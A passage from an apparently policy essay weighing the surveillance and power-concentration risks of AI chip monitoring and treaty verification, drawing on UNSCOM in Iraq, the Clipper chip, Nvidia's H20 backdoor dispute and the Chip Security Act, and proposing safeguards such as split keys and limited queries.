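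American officials did not deny receiving intelligence, but they called it a by-product of the inspectors' mission (Lippman and Goshko, 1999, *'Spying' by UNSCOM Denied*) and denied having worked with UNSCOM to overthrow Saddam. One exasperated White House aide told Time that "the whole purpose of UNSCOM was to spy on Iraq". Officials also blamed Iraq for using the same institutions to guard its weapons and its regime. This argument has some merit, since the Special Security Office did both jobs. But it also means that a rule about the purpose of the monitoring would have achieved little. The receiver picked up everything, and its owners decided what to hand over.

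A more serious report followed in March. CBS News' *Did US Inspectors Spy On Iraq?* summarises the Washington Post's finding that American agents had posed as UN inspectors for three years to spy on the Iraqi military, and that UNSCOM had neither known about the operation nor benefited from it. A White House spokesman acknowledged that the US had gathered intelligence, said it was all meant to support UNSCOM, and would not discuss whether UNSCOM had known. The January report probably describes a different operation, which UNSCOM had asked for. Both reports relied on unnamed officials, but the government's admissions confirm the main point about the radio messages.

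UNSCOM's inspectors left Iraq just before the December bombing and never went back. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Iraq Weapons Inspections 1991-1998* describes UNSCOM's replacement as a weaker body that at first could not share classified information with intelligence agencies. According to the Arms Control Association's *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime*, a UN panel had recommended using UN employees as inspectors wherever possible, instead of experts on loan from governments. That would have made it harder to plant an agent on a team, but whoever owned the radio receiver could still have kept the recordings.

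The claim that inspectors will spy is therefore the best supported of the four. Under an AI treaty with mutual inspection, the inspectors would openly work for a rival government, so the host would at least know whom to hide things from. The host could also respond in kind, which Iraq could not do because it had lost a war and had no right to inspect American sites. But retaliation deters only the spying that a host discovers. An inspector who learned where power and cooling enter a data centre would also know how to disable it, and the reports about the 1998 bombing suggest that someone would record this information.

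### The Clipper chip

In April 1993 the Clinton administration proposed the Clipper chip, which the National Security Agency had designed to encrypt telephone calls. Each chip had its own secret key, and the government would keep a copy in two halves, one at a standards agency in the Commerce Department and the other at the Treasury. Police with legal authority to tap a call could obtain both halves and listen. The government disclosed this access but classified the encryption method, so outsiders could not check whether the chip contained any other way in.

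The police also needed to know which key to ask for. Each call therefore began with a block of data that identified the chip and carried the key for that call in encrypted form. The receiving chip refused to work unless the block passed a 16-bit check. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T Bell Laboratories, found that this check was too short. A block of random data will pass about once in 2¹⁶ = 65,536 attempts, and Blaze's equipment could make that many in roughly forty minutes. A caller could therefore use the government's encryption with a fake block that was useless to the police.

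Blaze's finding is evidence for the evasion objection, since it let users shut the government out but gave intruders no access. It bears on abuse only indirectly, in that the agency's designers, working in secret, had missed a flaw that one outsider found within about a year, and so might also have missed one that exposed people's calls. The finding is a better example for Kantrowitz's case against secrecy than the one he chose. Few people bought Clipper telephones, and the government gave up on the plan within a few years.

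### China's questions about the H20

In July 2025 the Trump administration allowed Nvidia to resume selling its H20 AI chip to China. China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, then summoned the company to explain whether the chip had a backdoor, according to PC Gamer's *There is no such thing as a good secret backdoor, says Nvidia*. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia defiant over backdoors and kill switches in GPUs* adds that Chinese officials were worried about possible "tracking and positioning" functions. Nobody had shown that the H20 contained any.

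Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber Jr., replied in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, which the company published in English and Chinese. Reber denied that Nvidia's chips had kill switches or backdoors and argued that they never should. He compared a kill switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the customer's parking brake. He did not object to optional software that the customer controls, such as a feature for finding a lost phone.

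Reber cited the Clipper chip and called it a debacle. He wrote that researchers had found flaws that could let malicious parties tamper with the software, which doesn't describe Blaze's findings well. His broader point holds up better. A store of keys to everybody's telephone is an obvious target for thieves, and so is a system that can switch off everybody's AI chips.

Both sides would know about a treaty device and could examine it, so it need not be a secret backdoor of the kind Reber condemned. His objection to a single point of failure still applies if one party holds the only key.

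Nvidia had commercial reasons for its position, since it wanted to keep Chinese customers and avoid new obligations at home. In CPO Magazine's view, the post was addressed to American lawmakers at least as much as to Beijing. Some of those lawmakers wanted the functions that China suspected. The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would have required tracking and left open the possibility of further measures such as remote kill switches, according to Slashdot's *Nvidia Rejects US Demand For Backdoors in AI Chips*. Even if Reber's denial was entirely true, a Chinese buyer could not know from it what Congress would order Nvidia to add to the next chip, or to the next software update for the current one.

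Neither case includes a proven instance of secret access, so the evidence for this claim is much weaker than the evidence for the one about spying. But suspicion helped to defeat Clipper, and it brought Nvidia before a regulator over a chip that may have had no means of secret access. A manufacturer's denial will not satisfy a rival state, so the designs in which each side runs its own device and compares the results are worth their extra cost.

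### What the Chip Security Act would require

The Chip Security Act is meant to catch smugglers rather than verify a treaty, but it is still a fair test of whether monitoring spreads to other uses, because it would be among the first laws to require monitoring of AI chips and its text has changed several times. PolicyRisk's *Chip Security Act* summarises the original Senate bill. An amendment filed with the House Rules Committee (2025) revised the deadline, and Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes the version the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed.

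| Version | Deadline | What an exported chip would need |
|---|---|---|
| Senate bill, 2025 | 180 days | Location verification, with reports of diversion or tampering |
| House amendment, August 2025 | One year | A mechanism that permits location verification |
| House committee text, March 2026 | One year | Any approved mechanism that can show illegal diversion, which may be a periodic site audit |

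The requirements have weakened. In the latest of these texts, the Commerce Department can choose among about four kinds of mechanism and must achieve reliable verification only "to the maximum extent practicable". Rehman, who says she has no legal training, reasonably complains that "periodic" audits need not be random, so a smuggler could move the chips back in time for the visit. She suspects that industry pressure lengthened the deadlines. The Semiconductor Industry Association had called the tracking rules "new, untested, and potentially infeasible".

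The committee voted 42 to 0 for the bill (The Lobby News, *Chip Security Act*), a week after prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro with diverting Nvidia chips to Chinese buyers (Bloomberg Government, *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case*, 2026). By July, senators planned to attach it and two other AI chip bills to the annual defence bill (Office of Senator Banks, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride*, 2026). Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed the chip measures on 3 December (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026, citing Politico). Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, writes that three export-control bills, presumably the same three, had needed only his approval. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so the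 Act will probably become law in some form, but it had not by 4 December.

### What tracking reveals about customers

A location check is of little use without a list of where each chip is supposed to be. *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, recommends making a single body responsible for knowing every chip's intended location, even after the chip has changed hands several times.

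Such a list would show which foreign companies use American AI chips, how many each has and where, and it would need updating whenever a company expanded, moved or sold equipment. Competitors would pay well for this information. To avoid conflicts of interest, CSET wants a third party to run the servers, certified by the Commerce Department's export-control bureau. This would keep chip designers from seeing one another's customers, or their own customers' resales. It would protect customers much less from the American government, since the bureau could presumably pressure an operator it certifies.

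Physical inspections may be more intrusive than location checks. An auditor who walks round a data centre counting chips also sees the building, the other equipment and perhaps the staff. Location checks are also cheaper. Tavenner reports in *Should We Track AI Chips?* that CSET's researchers simulated more than 10 million scenarios, and that physical inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar. This low cost makes location checks better for enforcement but also more tempting to extend, because covering another hundred thousand chips costs comparatively little once the servers are running.

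Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) summarises an interview with Congressman Bill Foster, a sponsor of the Chip Security Act. Foster plans a stricter bill in the new year that would require a licence to operate an advanced AI chip, with a check before the chip could connect. He also says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that tracking was feasible: "yeah, of course we can do this." Licensing would give officials much more power than tracking, because they could stop a chip from working rather than just find out that it had moved. A licence requirement could also apply to chips at an American university, whereas the Chip Security Act covers only chips sent to or moved within foreign countries.

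Pressure from industry reduced the bill's demands, and then a sponsor proposed larger ones. This happened in public, through a legislature, so it is not quite the creeping surveillance that Finney had in mind. But it suggests that once officials believe a kind of monitoring is feasible, some of them will ask for more.

An AI treaty could require governments to monitor their own citizens from the first day, without any mission creep. Under the draft treaty that bans holding more than 16 H100s together outside a monitored facility, a government could not comply without finding out which of its own companies, universities and hobbyists had them. The important question is then what else the government may do with the records. A ministry that could see what every cluster was running could look for an opposition party's campaign software as easily as for a forbidden training run.

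### Shutting rivals out

Some fear that a state or coalition that controlled compute could hold power for as long as it liked by keeping everyone else from building advanced AI. Monopolies usually weaken because somebody builds an alternative. A coalition that tracked every chip, approved every sale and banned unlicensed research could prevent that, and could describe each refusal as a safety measure. It would also keep any advanced AI that its own monitored facilities were allowed to run, and might use that AI to help with the monitoring.

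The United States already tries to hold a rival back by controlling chips, without a treaty. Another of the bills bound for the defence package, the AI Overwatch Act, would stop Nvidia from selling Blackwell chips to China for at least 18 months. Washington still allows sales of the previous generation case by case. Smuggling weakens these controls, and verification would help to prevent it. A register built to reassure two rivals about each other would also be very effective at keeping third countries out.

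The usual reply is that a race without verification also concentrates power. If one company or government automates AI research before the others, its lead may grow until nobody can catch up, with no agreed limits on what it does next. Even without a treaty, five American companies already own most of the world's AI computing power.

This reply is right that leaving AI unmonitored does not spread power around, but it does not follow that monitoring would concentrate power less. The losers of a race would keep their chips and could lawfully keep trying to catch up, which they could not do under a coalition. However, a coalition of the United States and China would contain two governments that distrust each other, a check that a lone winner would not face. A treaty between rivals therefore looks safer than either a single victor or a licensing system run by one country, but only while they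 remain rivals. If they came to prefer sharing control to competing for it, everyone else would have little recourse.

No historical case tests this claim directly. The closest is the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which gives little reason to expect such privileges to end soon. After more than half a century, it still recognises only the original five nuclear-weapon states.

### Safeguards that do not need goodwill

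Finney feared in 1998 that supporters of transparency would get monitoring built but "fail in directing it at the seats of power". A safeguard protects against this only if it still works when the people in charge don't want it to.

Publishing the design of every device would have let critics examine the Clipper chip before anyone built a telephone around it. Publication also requires little goodwill in a treaty, since either side can refuse to install a device it has not examined. But it does not change who is monitored. If the United States published all the code for a location-tracking program that applied only to foreign buyers, the program would still apply only to them.

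Splitting the keys can give more protection, depending on who holds them. Clipper's keys were split in two, but agencies of the same administration held both halves, so the arrangement relied on the goodwill that Finney doubted. Splitting the keys between the United States and China would rely on self-interest instead, since each country would refuse to let the other widen the range of questions.

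Requiring two keys lets either holder block a legitimate check by refusing to use its own. One remedy is to let the routine pass-or-fail check run without any keys and require them only for changes. Another is to have five holders, any three of whom can act, so that it would take three dishonest holders to misuse the system or block a check.

Keys held by rival governments protect those governments from each other, but they don't protect citizens from their own governments. Beijing has no reason to stop Washington from watching Americans, and might agree to a change that let both governments watch their own people more closely. Protecting citizens would require giving a key to someone else. *Exploring the Relevance of Data Privacy-Enhancing Technologies for AI Governance Use Cases* discusses a similar division of control for sensitive AI models, with groups that safeguard vulnerable people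 among the possible holders. A civil liberties organisation with one of the five keys could not block a change alone, but it would know that someone had requested one and could disclose the request if its contract allowed.

Devices that respond only to agreed queries are the best remedy for what went wrong with the radio receiver in Iraq. In *Security without Dystopia*, Drexler adds limits on how often anyone may query them and how far back the records go. Suppose a treaty covers 100,000 chips, and each month the verifier may check 300 chosen at random and learn only whether each is where it should be. If 1% of the chips had gone missing, the verifier would have a 95% chance of noticing within a month. It would check any particular chip only about once in 28 years, too rarely to track a customer. This limit would constrain even a dishonest verifier, as long as the verifier couldn't change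 it or choose the chips. Such a limit would suit a treaty better than export enforcement, where officials want to trace individual smugglers.

Drexler's sketch of a domestic security system is less reassuring. AI systems inside a secure boundary would have access to rich sources of information but could report only specific threats, and human investigators could see more if there were substantial evidence of a serious danger. Someone would have to decide which dangers count as serious. The system would also hold the raw information, so a future government could gain access to it just by changing the rules. A device that never collects the information is safer than one that collects it but restricts access.

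An expiry date forces supporters of monitoring to win the argument for it again. The Non-Proliferation Treaty had a similar provision. Its members agreed to decide after 25 years whether to continue it, which gave countries without nuclear weapons some leverage over those that had promised to disarm. In 1995 the countries without nuclear weapons gave up that leverage by agreeing to extend the treaty indefinitely. Monitoring hardware also stays in place after the law that required it expires. An expiry date would depend less on goodwill if the devices stopped reporting on the agreed day unless enough key-holders renewed them, although a cheat would then know how long to wait.

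Courts and legislatures come closest to what Finney wanted, because they can use the monitoring system's own records to check the people who run it. The US government's collection of telephone records shows how that can fail. The Patriot Act of 2001 let the government obtain business records for terrorism investigations until a set expiry date. In 2006 a secret court agreed that the National Security Agency could use the law to collect records of most Americans' calls. In 2009 a judge of that court found that the agency had broken the program's rules so often that the rules had never worked properly. Congress kept renewing the law, though many of its members did not know how the agency was using it. Congress ended the bulk collection only in 2015, two years after Edward Snowden, a contractor, gave documents about it to journalists.

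The court could see the records, but its proceedings were hidden from the public. A treaty could improve on this by requiring judges to publish how often they had found misuse, though that would help little in China, where the courts answer to the Communist Party. The treaty could also protect people like Snowden. The whistleblower programmes that Baker and colleagues propose are for employees who want to tell the verifier about a cheating laboratory, so an inspector who discovered that the verifier was spying would need somewhere else to report it.
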